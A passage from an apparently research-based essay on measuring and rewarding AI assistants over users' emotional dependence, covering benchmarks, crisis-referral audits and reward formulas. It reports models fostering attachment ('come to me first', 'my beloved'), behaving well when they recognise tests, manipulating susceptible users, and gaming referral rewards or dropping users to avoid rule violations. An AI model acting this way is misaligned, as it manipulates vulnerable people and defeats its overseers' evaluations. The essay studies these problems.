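Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules, though it acknowledges that rules are more transparent and make violations easier to spot. One of its reasons bears directly on dependence. If Claude were trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did the person no good, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and that trait could show up in quite different conversations. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding, not an experimental result, but it is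 a plausible drawback of grading replies by whether they contain a required sentence.

### Scores since October 2025

OpenAI now routinely tests its models for emotional reliance before release and reports the scores in its system cards. The score first dropped within weeks, when GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI presented as more conversational than its predecessor, scored 0.945 on the hard conversations, compared with 0.986 for the October model. In the same table, the August model scored 0.688, compared with 0.507 in the October addendum, so the test had evidently changed in between. A single case can't show that a warmer style causes more violations, but one would expect that trade-off.

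OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares these scores with measurements from live trials, in which some users got the new model and others the old one. For GPT-5.1 Instant, both indicated a slight decline, though the live evidence was weak. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, the test score fell from 0.812 to 0.785, but the live measurements showed an improvement with high statistical confidence. Both results may be right, because the test conversations are very different from most live ones. They are typically very long and contain bad replies from older models, which the new model has to recover from.

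By August 2026 OpenAI was also testing its models with simulated users who react to each reply and keep pressing. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), graders check every message the model sends in these conversations, and the score is the share of messages that break no policy. The company also reported a test for users under 18, built from difficult real conversations.

| Model | Emotional reliance, simulated users | Emotional reliance, under-18 test |
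|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.987 | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.965 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.988 | 0.944 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.989 | 0.937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.961 | 0.921 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 0.965 | 0.927 |

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the June model on emotional reliance, and no increase in undesired replies during live trials. The scores look nearly perfect partly because they are calculated per message. If 3.9% of Sol's replies fail and the failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has about a 55% chance of containing at least one failure. At the June model's 1.1%, the chance is about 20%. Failures probably cluster, which would make both figures too high, and the simulated users are deliberately difficult. Still, people have whole conversations with an assistant,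 and a per-message score understates how often one of them goes wrong.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than Sol on emotional reliance among under-18s and at least as well on its other safety tests. In the newer area of spoken conversation, OpenAI gave its voice model GPT-Live-1 a score of 0.91 for emotional reliance on synthetic prompts written to provoke bad replies, compared with 0.72 for its AVM voice model.

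Anthropic's published results relate to dependence less directly. Its post on protecting users' well-being focuses on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of usage policy, user well-being, child safety and bias, taken together.

### Independent benchmarks

Outside researchers have also written standards and applied them to many companies' models. INTIMA, by Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Giada Pistilli and Yacine Jernite, has the simplest design, with 368 single messages covering 31 kinds of behaviour. Each reply is classed as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary, or neutral. *CoMPASS* reports that replies reinforcing companionship were the most common kind among the models tested with INTIMA, which included GPT-5 mini and Claude 4. HumaneBench, a 2025 project of the organization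 Building Humane Technology, also starts from stated principles. According to the comparison in *EUDAIMONIA*, it relies on constructed scenarios and only partly covers sycophancy and human-like behaviour.

*EUDAIMONIA* starts from the opening messages in WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. A series of increasingly capable models searched for casual chats in which the reply broke one of the paper's design rules. Other models then rewrote near misses to make a violation more likely while keeping the topic and tone. This produced 969 messages and 3,147 checks, each of which tests whether a reply breaks one of nine rules. The rules forbid, among other things, unsolicited flattery, hiding that the chatbot is an AI from someone who treats it as a person, and offering the chatbot as a replacement for human connection. More than 30 psychologists contributed to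 the rules in listening sessions, as did safety staff at AI companies and lawyers involved in cases about young people harmed by chatbots.

Of 26 models, Grok-4.7 broke the rules least often, on 13.8% of checks. GPT-6 Astra followed at 19.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 was at 28.6%, and the open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models were around 60%. Longer reasoning before answering made no difference in the one model tested this way. Across all 26 models, the rule against replacing human relationships was broken 63% of the time, as often as the rule on disclosing that the chatbot is an AI. On 229 longer, private conversations, violations were more common but the models ranked in a similar order, so the best models did not do well simply by training on the public questions.

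OpenAI's models fail far more of these checks than of the company's own emotional-reliance tests. One reason is that the researchers kept only checks that ChatGPT or one of three older models had failed. Another is that the rules cover much more than dependence, including slang and words like "we" that suggest the chatbot is human. The two standards also conflict on what a good reply is. As an example of improved behaviour, OpenAI published a reply to a user who likes talking to AI more than to real people. In it, the assistant says "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", but also that it is glad the user enjoys their talks and that "I can be here anytime you want to think out loud". Under the code in *EUDAIMONIA*, expressing feelings and presenting the chatbot as always available are both violations, so a strict grader could fail this reply.

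Every rule in that code is a default that an informed adult may override, for example by asking for role-play. A companion character that says it missed the user does not break the code if the user asked for such a character. Under the code, the chatbot should still break character when the user shows signs of dependence. This is a sensible limit, but it requires the chatbot to tell a dependent user from a devoted one using only the conversation.

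*CoMPASS* adds sustained pressure. Claude Sonnet 4 plays one of four users, such as Ray, a recently widowed retiree who opens with small talk. For up to 12 turns, the user pushes the chatbot to accept human qualities, return affection, take over decisions, or do all three. A control version of the same user doesn't push. Two judge models score each reply on seven signals, from 0 for keeping a boundary to 3 for actively reinforcing the attachment. Over 800 conversations with eight models, combining all three kinds of pressure raised the overall score of every model except the two Claude models. Average scores ran from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older, fast version of Grok. When a user was handing over his decisions, another Grok model told him to "come to me first".

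Large and small models from the same company behaved more alike than models of similar size from different companies. This suggests that post-training shapes the behaviour and that developers could therefore train it away. The evidence is indirect, since nobody in the study changed a model's training.

The two judges' disagreements are a reason for caution about using such scores as a reward. The judges ranked the eight models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, but they reached different verdicts on 10 of 24 planned comparisons. In seven of those, they disagreed about whether pressure had made the replies worse or better. One judge scored 52.4% of replies as 0 and the other only 8.9%, probably because the second judge too broadly applied a clause that scores ordinary empathy towards a distressed user as 1. Judges can disagree in this way and still rank models similarly, but training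 has to compare replies from a single model, and within single models the judges' scores had an average correlation of only 0.47.

### Passing without helping

If training rewards any reply that mentions real people when a user sounds attached, the easiest way to earn the reward is to add a closing line about how much friends matter. Ana would read the line on Monday, skim it on Tuesday, and stop noticing it by the following week, but a grader that looks at one conversation at a time would pass it every evening. The reply would earn the same reward whether or not Ana phoned anyone.

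Simulated users don't solve this, because usually no reply can help them. *CoMPASS* instructs the simulated person to keep escalating when the chatbot recommends talking to real people, and never to reach an insight because of something the chatbot said. Ray will never ring a former colleague, so a reply that would have persuaded a real widower to do so can score no better than a stock phrase that keeps the same boundary. Twelve turns is also a short conversation. In a 36-turn trial run, the older Grok model ended up calling the user "my beloved" and supporting the user's choice to live entirely for the chatbot.

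Tests also become less useful once models score near the maximum. OpenAI designed its October 2025 tests so that models would not get close to a perfect score, but the first model it reported got 97%. Since then, scores on its tests for the general public have mostly been between 0.94 and 0.99, where a change of 0.02 may be noise. To keep measuring improvement, a developer needs new hard cases, which means scores from different years won't be comparable.

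A model may also behave well because it recognizes the test. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its alignment evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, and it tracks cases in which the model reasons about how a grader will score it. Those evaluations concern other kinds of behaviour, but a stranger who grows steadily more desperate and never takes advice seems easy to identify as a test. *CoMPASS* reports no sign of suspicion in the replies, but a model could suspect a test without saying so. Real messages should be harder to recognize as tests. In *EUDAIMONIA*, annotators shown pairs of real and rewritten messages picked the real one only 29% of the time when the rewrite had passed the naturalness check, which is worse than guessing.

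A more serious problem is a model that misbehaves only with susceptible users, like the one in the 2024 experiments by Williams and colleagues. They tried two remedies, adding safety training and using another language model as a judge to filter out problematic replies during training. Both helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation. Grading against a written standard is similar to the second remedy. If a judge removes the manipulation it detects but the reward still favours manipulation, training will favour the kinds the judge misses.

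Testing has improved since then, with live trials, graders that read every message, and separate scores for teenagers. These would probably catch a model that had become clingy with everybody, as GPT-4o became sycophantic in 2025, but they are less suited to catching one that singles out a few people. Apart from the scores for teenagers, OpenAI does not publish separate results by how susceptible users are, and the four personas in *CoMPASS* differ in age and circumstances but push equally hard. A better test would send the same message from users with different histories, some of them gullible or already dependent, and compare the replies. The standard also works better if developers remove the reward for approval and continued use, so that the judge is not the only safeguard against manipulative replies.

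### What Ana and Ben would hear

The standard works fairly well if Ana writes that she would rather talk to the assistant than to her sister. OpenAI's sample reply to a nearly identical message ends by asking what makes talking to the assistant easier. Ana might answer that she is embarrassed to call her sister after so many months of silence, and the assistant can help with that.

On most evenings, though, Ana writes about her landlord or her new manager. Nothing in those messages signals attachment, so a friendly, practical reply rightly passes. Six hours a week of such replies also pass, even if they have replaced her calls to her sister.

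A user named Ben might mention that the assistant is the only one he has spoken to all week. He is only stating a fact about his life, but a grader that looks for exclusive attachment may well want the reply to encourage other contact. OpenAI's sample reply tells the user "you deserve connection with others too", which is true but doesn't help Ben. Anthropic's test is more flexible. The assistant could keep him company, ask once whether he would like help finding other people to talk to, and drop the subject if he says no. Under the code in *EUDAIMONIA*, Ben could ask for a companion character and get a warm one. But if he were distressed and the assistant comforted him in its own voice, a grader could mark it down for presenting itself as a source of comfort. The code therefore allows more warmth in role-play than outside it.

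OpenAI estimates that about three messages in 10,000 show signs of attachment. A standard that changes only the replies to those messages reduces satisfaction and use very little, which probably helps explain why developers adopted it before any of the more ambitious objectives. Because it changes so few replies, it also leaves Ana's ordinary evenings as they were.

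## Rewarding successful referrals to people and services

An assistant's replies can keep meeting a written standard by mentioning friends, even if the user never contacts any of them. One remedy is to reward the assistant for the outcome of a suggestion rather than for making it. The assistant would earn a reward only if the user contacted someone, benefited, and would not have made contact otherwise.

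### From suggestion to help

A referral is a suggestion to contact a particular person or service outside the conversation, such as a sister, a doctor or a crisis line. "You deserve support" is too vague to count, because nobody could later check whether the user followed it. A referral succeeds in stages, and each stage needs separate evidence.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence | Who sees the evidence |
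|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested | The assistant names a person or service | The text of the reply | The developer |
| Accepted | The user agrees to try | The user's answer, or a click on a link | The developer, and the service behind the link |
| Contacted | The user calls, writes or books | A later check-in, or the service's records | The developer or the service |
| Attended | The appointment or conversation takes place | Confirmation by the provider | The provider, and the developer if the provider shares it |
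| Helped | The user is better off | Questionnaires before and after, or the user's own view months later | Whoever runs the follow-up |

Many people drop out after being referred to a service. *Short-Form Psychoeducation Videos*, a study of how to prepare patients for therapy, reports that 1.8 million people had a referral in 2023 to NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression. Only 1.2 million attended a first session, and fewer than 700,000 attended a second, which is the first with their own therapist. A developer who counted referrals would count more than twice as many people as met that therapist.

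The later stages are better evidence of whether the user got help, but measuring them requires more private data. A developer can find suggestions in its own logs, but to learn about attendance it would need a clinic to disclose that a named person is a patient there. A chatbot that belongs to the service avoids this problem. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments* describes one that NHS Talking Therapies services put on their websites. The chatbot collects contact details, demographic information and scores on depression and anxiety questionnaires, and attaches them to the referral record for the clinicians. A general assistant isn't part of the user's care in this way. If it refers Ana to an old friend, there is no provider to ask, and the developer can learn what happened only from Ana.

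### Counting the contacts a referral adds

Suppose two assistants each talk to 100 users who might benefit from a counsellor. One refers all 100, and 2% follow through, so 2 people attend an appointment. The other refers only the 30 whose situation seems to call for it and explains what a first appointment is like. 20% of them follow through, so 6 people attend. Rewarding each referral with one point gives the first assistant 100 points and the second 30, while rewarding each attended appointment gives them 2 and 6.

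Some people would have gone anyway. If one person in each group would have booked without any prompting, and both assistants referred that person, the blanket assistant added one appointment and the selective one added five. Now take another 100 users, six of whom have already decided to see a counsellor and say so. An assistant that refers only those six also records six appointments, but it has added none. The quantity worth rewarding is therefore a difference:

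added contacts = contacts with the referral − contacts the same users would have made without it

The last term is a baseline. As with the baseline for dependence, a developer can estimate it only for groups, through a randomized comparison. It would be wrong to withhold a crisis line from someone who is suicidal, but the developer can give everyone the number and vary what else the assistant says.

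By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a trial needs about 2,300 people in each group to reliably distinguish a 2% rate of follow-through on referrals from a 1% rate. A company with millions of users can compare versions of an assistant this way, but it cannot score each reply on whether it led to a contact that would not otherwise have happened. Any reward for individual replies would have to be based on something easier to observe, and the easiest is whether the reply suggested a person or service.

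### What chatbots do when the user says no

Most tests of how chatbots handle suicidal users check only whether the chatbot suggests getting help. California's law requiring companion chatbots to refer such users to crisis services also goes no further than the referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when users turn the suggestion down. In September 2026, the researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, 150 per chatbot. Each conversation opened with one of 15 disclosures that clinicians had adapted from a standard rating scale. The disclosures covered three levels of severity: a passive wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide, and an intention to act.

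When the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined with up to ten prepared refusals, starting with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The user sent another refusal only if the chatbot still recommended outside help. Then the user asked to change the subject and talked about medieval history. The main measure, persistence, is the number of refusals, from 0 to 10, after which a chatbot was still recommending help.

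Every conversation contained a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the chatbot's first reply. Nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. Mean persistence after refusals ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight chatbots dropped the recommendation at the first refusal at least half the time. Across all chatbots, 27.4% of conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal.

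Some of the other things the researchers coded complicate any ranking by persistence. The table gives percentages for seven of the chatbots.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked about safety, after refusal | Offered to keep talking, after refusal | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3 | 11.0 | 26.3 | 82.0 |
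| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 78.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 82.7 |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 83.5 | 97.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 76.0 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated the referral, but it hardly ever asked whether the user was safe or offered to keep talking. Claude Opus 5.5 did the opposite while the user was refusing, then returned to the referral in three quarters of conversations once the subject had changed. The longer a chatbot persisted with the referral, the less often it presented itself as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). Claude Opus 5, for example, replied to one user's first refusal with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." Under a written standard, that reply could well count as a fault in a conversation about dependence.

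Persistence rose only a little with the severity of the disclosure, from an average of 3.0 refusals for a passive wish to 4.3 for an intention to act. Severity made more difference after the change of subject, when chatbots referred again in 40.0% of the passive cases and 68.4% of those with intent. In all five pairs of successive chatbot versions in the audit, the newer version persisted less. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs and slightly, from near the maximum, in the Gemini Flash pair. In the two Claude pairs, it was already low and could fall only a little. Nepal and colleagues say their data can't explain the trend.

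Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was keeping them from seeking it. Asking this is central to gatekeeper training, which teaches laypeople to persuade someone in a suicidal crisis to accept help.

If training rewarded chatbots only for suggesting a person or service, all 17 would already score close to the maximum. The reward would not distinguish Gemini 3.7 Flash from Claude Opus 5.5, or encourage either to ask about obstacles. Rewarding a suggestion in every later reply would be worse, because it would favour repetition. The judge model in the audit counted even a passing remark that a crisis line is always there as a suggestion, so a chatbot could score ten out of ten by adding the same sentence to each message.

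A scripted user cannot show how the chatbots' responses would affect a real person. The scripted user refused in the same words each time, so it could not answer a question about obstacles or be persuaded to call. Real people can soften, explain themselves or change their minds. Some might call the crisis line the fourth time the chatbot mentions it, and others might close the app. Nepal and colleagues leave open how persistent a chatbot should be. They also tested the models directly, without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add. Their results describe how chatbots behave after a refusal, but the most persistent chatbot is not necessarily the one whose users most often get help.

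### Trials that measured uptake

Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, tested asking people about obstacles to using crisis services. Koko, an app on which people help one another with distressing thoughts, randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions. Software then identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, with human moderators reviewing the doubtful cases. All of them saw a list of crisis services. In the treatment version, a simple rule-based bot also asked how likely they were to use one. Anyone who answered "not likely" got a menu of reasons. The most common choices were just wanting to chat (53.1%), not wanting the police called (42.5%) and thoughts that felt too intense (30.7%). Each choice brought up a short reply, for example that crisis lines send emergency services in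 fewer than 1% of cases.

Some hours later the bot asked whether they had tried any of the services. Among the 41.3% who answered, 48.9% of the treatment group said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. If we assume that everyone who did not answer had not tried any, the figures are 20.5% and 16.1%, or one more person using a crisis service for every 23 people flagged.

A raw count would exaggerate the treatment's effect, because for every 49 people in the treatment group who reported using a service, about 40 would have done so after seeing the list alone. The comparison also doesn't show how many would have found help without the list. And users reported the outcome themselves, to the bot that had made the suggestion.

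*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024), a later Dutch trial, had less encouraging results. It recruited visitors to a helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts and little intention of contacting the helpline. Half received a message tailored to their reason for holding back, with quotations from counsellors and from a person who had sought help. The other half received general advice. Of the 772 who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group clicked through to the helpline, against 35.7% of the others, a difference well within chance. Yet the tailored group rated themselves more likely to make contact later and were more satisfied. A reward based on stated intentions or satisfaction would therefore have favoured the tailored message, while a reward based on clicks would not. Clicks are also an incomplete measure, because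 the helpline is anonymous and the researchers could not see who rang the following week.

In the Dutch trial, both groups had to say why they were reluctant and only the reply differed, whereas Koko's control group got neither the question nor the reply. Jaroszewski and colleagues also found that use of services did not depend on which reasons people explored, or how many. Perhaps asking people why they are reluctant has more effect than the reply. Neither trial tested this, but a chatbot developer could do so cheaply.

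*Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2023) used a better outcome measure, the number of referrals that NHS services publish. The study covers Limbic Access, the self-referral chatbot on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies services. It compared 14 services that introduced the chatbot with 14 similar ones that kept an ordinary web form, over the three months before and after each launch. Referrals rose by 15% with the chatbot and by 6% without it, so the chatbot probably added about nine referrals for every 100 received before the launch.

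The rise was steeper in some minority groups, including people from ethnic minorities (31%) and non-binary people (235%, from small starting numbers). *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, the researchers' later account of the published study, gives these figures as 29% and 179%. Patient feedback suggested that some people found it easier not to deal with a human, and that the questions made others realize they needed treatment.

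The evidence is weaker than that of a randomized trial, since the services that bought the chatbot may have been making other improvements, and most of the researchers worked for its maker. It also covers only whether people contacted a service. In a commentary summarized by George Wigmore for City, University of London, Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing, wanted further research to ensure that better access leads to good treatment and outcomes. And people who open a therapy service's website are already looking for therapy. Making it easier for them to ask for it, as the chatbot did, is a smaller task than persuading someone to seek therapy when they only came to a general assistant to talk.

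### Alerting a trusted contact

Another approach is to contact someone on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) announced an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or caregiver, who must accept within a week. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*, the feature extends the alerts that parents of linked teenage accounts could already receive.

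If OpenAI's software detects a possible risk of suicide, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* adds that ChatGPT encourages the user to reach out to the contact themselves and suggests ways to start the conversation. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they judge the risk serious, they send the contact a short alert with guidance but no transcript.

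The alert spares users from having to act during a crisis, but they must have set it up beforehand, which seems to be its weak point. When a reporter and a producer created a new account for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), they found no mention of the alert. The producer asked the voice version about it, and ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work with voice, that ChatGPT "may" mention it to distressed users who type, and that adoption was good, but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention expert, told NPR that ideally every user would hear about it before any emergency.

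Sign-ups and alerts are easy to count, but neither would make a good reward. An assistant rewarded for alerts would have a reason to make users sound worse than they are. OpenAI's human reviewers would catch some of this, but they work from the same conversation. The contact's response to an alert matters more, but OpenAI has published no figures on it.

### How an assistant could earn the reward without helping

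Developers penalize replies that break their rules, and a long conversation with a distressed person offers many chances to break one. If an assistant is also rewarded for referrals, it may learn that it is safest to give a phone number and stop. The three most persistent chatbots in the audit, two Gemini models and Grok 4.7, seldom offered to continue after a refusal, while the others did so in at least 82.5% of replies. Nobody outside the companies knows whether training caused this. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which safety guardrails harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments. A developer could withhold credit for any referral that comes with a refusal to keep talking.

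If the reward depends on attendance, an assistant can raise it most easily by referring users who were already likely to go. At Koko, 69.0% of those who said they were very likely to use a crisis service reported doing so, compared with 43.3% of those who said they weren't likely. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of suicide prevention services, reports that 44% of suicidal or crisis callers who received a referral from the US crisis line went on to use mental health care, and that those with insurance or already in treatment were more likely to do so. An assistant that learned to recognize and refer such people would look very effective. Subtracting a randomized baseline removes most of this credit, but only for groups, not for single replies.

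Self-reports can be gamed in a different way. An assistant that asks "Did you manage to make that call?" encourages users to say yes, especially if they are fond of it. Training could make the question more leading, or teach the assistant to follow up only with users who had sounded keen. The check-in should therefore come from a separate survey with fixed wording, sent to a random sample, and people who don't answer should count as not having followed through. This will undercount successful referrals, since many people will have followed through without saying so, but the rule applies equally to both groups in a trial.

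Payments for referrals could also distort the measure. If an online therapy company pays the developer for each new client, the model earns the same reward for an appointment there as for one at a free clinic, but only the first brings in revenue, and the developer's staff will notice which prompts and rankings increase it. Counting only users who report benefit some months later would help. A simpler safeguard is to take no payment for referrals, or at least to keep the people who define the reward away from those contracts.

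The most dangerous error is referring a user to someone who harms them. A reward for contact counts a call to a controlling father as a success, just like a call to a kind aunt. Among Koko users who confirmed that they were in a crisis, about 3% named abuse as their main problem. An assistant that tells every distressed user to confide in family will eventually send one of them back to an abuser. The assistant needs to ask whom the user feels safe with before it suggests a relative. Trusted Contact handles this sensibly, since the user chooses the person in advance and can remove them at any time.

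### Referrals nobody wanted

The arithmetic above gave no weight to the people who got a suggestion and ignored it. The blanket assistant made 98 such suggestions to add one appointment, and the selective one made 24 to add five. If each ignored suggestion costs the user c, measured as a fraction of the value of one added appointment, the totals are

blanket: 1 − 98c

selective: 5 − 24c

The blanket assistant does more harm than good once c exceeds about 0.01, and the selective one only above about 0.21. An ignored suggestion may only irritate someone briefly, but it can also make a person who has just confided something painful feel that the assistant wants to be rid of them. If they stop confiding, later suggestions will not reach them.

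Many of these users are already in care. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Most were receiving clinical care, and the most common reason for using AI was not wanting to burden others. Suggesting a therapist does not help people already in care, and a careless measure would count their next appointment as a successful referral. Asking what makes it hard to talk to a friend might at least bring up the fear of being a burden.

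Letting users rate referrals could discourage unwanted ones. The same survey suggests this is dangerous in a crisis, because people with more severe problems had less desire for the chatbot to escalate. An assistant trained on their ratings would learn to stop referring the people at greatest risk. For suicidal users, it makes more sense to require the assistant to at least ask about safety and name a specific service, regardless of ratings, and to test in trials what it should say after a refusal. In other situations, user ratings can reasonably count against repeated suggestions.

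### Ana's friend and Ben's telephone

Ana already sees her sister and two old friends for four hours a week. If the assistant suggests calling her sister on Sunday, it may be rewarded for a call she would have made anyway. A more useful referral would suggest something she wouldn't do on her own, such as writing to one of the friends to propose a regular evening. If the assistant asks what is stopping her, she may say that she fears being a nuisance, and they could draft the message together. Only Ana can report whether the evening took place and whether she was glad of it. Her report is good enough for a trial that gives thousands of similar users different versions of the assistant, but it is too easy to influence for a reward attached to a single conversation. Even if the evening goes well, the referral reward doesn't account for the six hours a week she spends with the assistant.

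Ben has no friend or relative to ring or to name as a trusted contact. A reward for suggestions would train the assistant to urge him every day to reach out. A reward for attendance would train it to stop suggesting help, because he is unlikely to attend, so he might not hear of a telephone befriending service or a therapist who works by video. The assistant should mention such a service once, ask whether anything about it puts him off, and offer to help with the first call. If he says no, it should keep talking to him and not raise the matter again unless his situation changes.

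## Penalizing the assistant's share of a user's support

Another proposal takes account of the hours Ana spends with the assistant, by penalizing the assistant's share of a user's support. If a is the support someone gets from the assistant and h is the support they get from people, the support share is

s = a / (a + h)

and training maximizes R − λs, with the share in place of the dependence score D. Ana's a is 6 and her h is 4, so her share is 0.6. The attraction of the formula is that it compares the assistant with the people it might replace, which a written standard for single replies cannot do.

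### What the fraction does to Ana and Ben

The share depends only on the ratio of a to h. If the assistant halves its time with Ana, her share falls to 3/7, or about 0.43. If she doubles her time with her sister and friends, it falls to the same value, 6/14. The assistant earns the same reward in both cases, although Ana loses three hours of support in the first and gains four in the second. One extra hour with people lowers her share slightly more than one hour less with the assistant (to 0.545 instead of 0.556). But training will favour reducing time with the assistant, because the assistant can cut a conversation short by itself, while an hour with her sister depends on Ana, her sister and a free evening.

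Ben's h is zero, so his share is 1 whether he talks to the assistant for ten minutes a week or ten hours. The penalty stays the same unless the assistant gives him no support at all, in which case the fraction is 0/0 and the developer has to choose its value. If that value is zero, a large enough λ makes refusing to comfort him the best policy. Suppose instead that Ben spends seven hours a week with the assistant and a befriending service starts to ring him for half an hour. The calls might help him more than anything else that year, but his share would fall only from 1 to 0.93.

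A cap on the share has an even stranger effect. Rearranging s ≤ c gives

a ≤ h · c / (1 − c)

With c at 0.5, the assistant may give each person at most as many hours of support as other people do. The limit is four hours for Ana, twenty for a woman with a large, talkative family, and zero for Ben, who gets no support from other people.

The share can also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. If Ana's sister goes abroad for a month and h drops from 4 to 2, the share rises to 0.75 and the penalty grows, even though the assistant's behavior hasn't changed.

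### What to count

Hours are the easiest measure to collect, at least on the assistant's side, because the company has the timestamps. But Ana spends part of her six hours on a letter to her landlord, which may not count as support. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users in *The Rise of AI Companions*. Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using the app, yet 51.0% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of those who shared their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. The share of users who get support from a chatbot therefore depends heavily on the definition.

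A developer could instead count the worries a person confides. In the same study, people with fewer close friends and relatives confided more in chatbots and were more likely to use them mainly for companionship, but they did not use them more intensively. A penalty on hours would therefore miss a difference that a penalty on confiding might catch. The associations are small, and all the data come from a single point in time.

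Asking people whom they would turn to first gives a different result again. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) polled US adults who had used AI for social or emotional purposes, broadly defined to include those who only wanted amusement. Of these, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. But only 11% would generally rather talk with AI than with friends or family, while 59% preferred people and 27% valued both about equally.

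Social scientists have long mapped support with name generators, questions that prompt people to list their contacts. A typical one asks who they have discussed important matters with in the past six months. Follow-up questions cover how close each contact is, how often they talk and whether the contacts know one another. Researchers use the answers to map the person's ties, called an ego network, and work out how many people they can draw on, how varied those people's roles are (relative, neighbour, colleague), and how much of the support comes from one of them. Shorter questionnaires, such as the Lubben Social Network Scale that Zhang and colleagues adapted, count only close relatives and friends.

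Suppose a name generator allowed chatbots as answers. Ana would list the assistant, her sister and her two friends, so the assistant's share of the names would be 0.25. If she confides eight worries out of ten in the assistant, its share of disclosures is 0.8. If she would call her sister first in an emergency, its share of first calls is zero. The emergency question comes closest to measuring dependence, because it concerns whether she still has someone when she most needs them. Emergencies are rare, so researchers have to ask about an imagined one.

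### Surveys that list chatbots beside people

*I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) points out that research on emotional support from AI has mostly studied the user and the chatbot as a pair, and has paid less attention to how the chatbot fits among the user's existing relationships. Some recent surveys ask people how easy it is to talk to chatbots, friends and parents. The answers don't measure the chatbot's share of a user's support, but they suggest what affects it.

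The largest of these surveys is Ipsos bva's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (2026), which covers 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. Of the 1,000 in France, 68% found it easy to talk about their problems with friends, 61% with parents, 51% with AI tools and 37% with a psychologist. Among those whose answers to a screening questionnaire suggested an anxiety disorder, 58% found it easy with AI tools, 55% with friends and 36% with parents.

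The figure for AI stays between 49% and 53% in every age group. Between the 11–12 and 23–25 age groups, the figure for friends falls from 81% to 57%, and the figure for parents falls from 85% to 42%. If shares of support follow the same pattern, the assistant's share rises with age because people become harder to talk to while the assistant stays the same, and a penalty on s would penalize the assistant for that change.

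In a Japanese survey by the advertising company Dentsu, *「対話型 AI」に感情を共有できる人は 64.9% 「親友」「母」に並ぶ“第 3の仲間”に* (2025), 64.9% of weekly AI users said they could share their feelings with AI, about the same share as for a best friend (64.6%) or their mother (62.7%). Only about a fifth of the people Dentsu screened used AI weekly, so the result describes regular users.

Surveys also give a rough idea of how many users resemble Ana and how many resemble Ben. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* surveyed 353 people who had used AI for emotional support. If they could no longer use a chatbot, 74% would have someone else to talk to about their mental health, and 17% would have nobody. The sample is small, but a penalty that fails for about one user in six is a serious problem.

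None of these surveys asks what would have happened without the chatbot. A questionnaire in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots, comes closer by asking respondents to recall a particular occasion and say what led them to a chatbot "rather than another resource". A user who answers that the friend she usually rings was asleep is in a different position from one who has stopped ringing friends, even though the assistant might account for the same share of both users' support.

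### Repairing the formula

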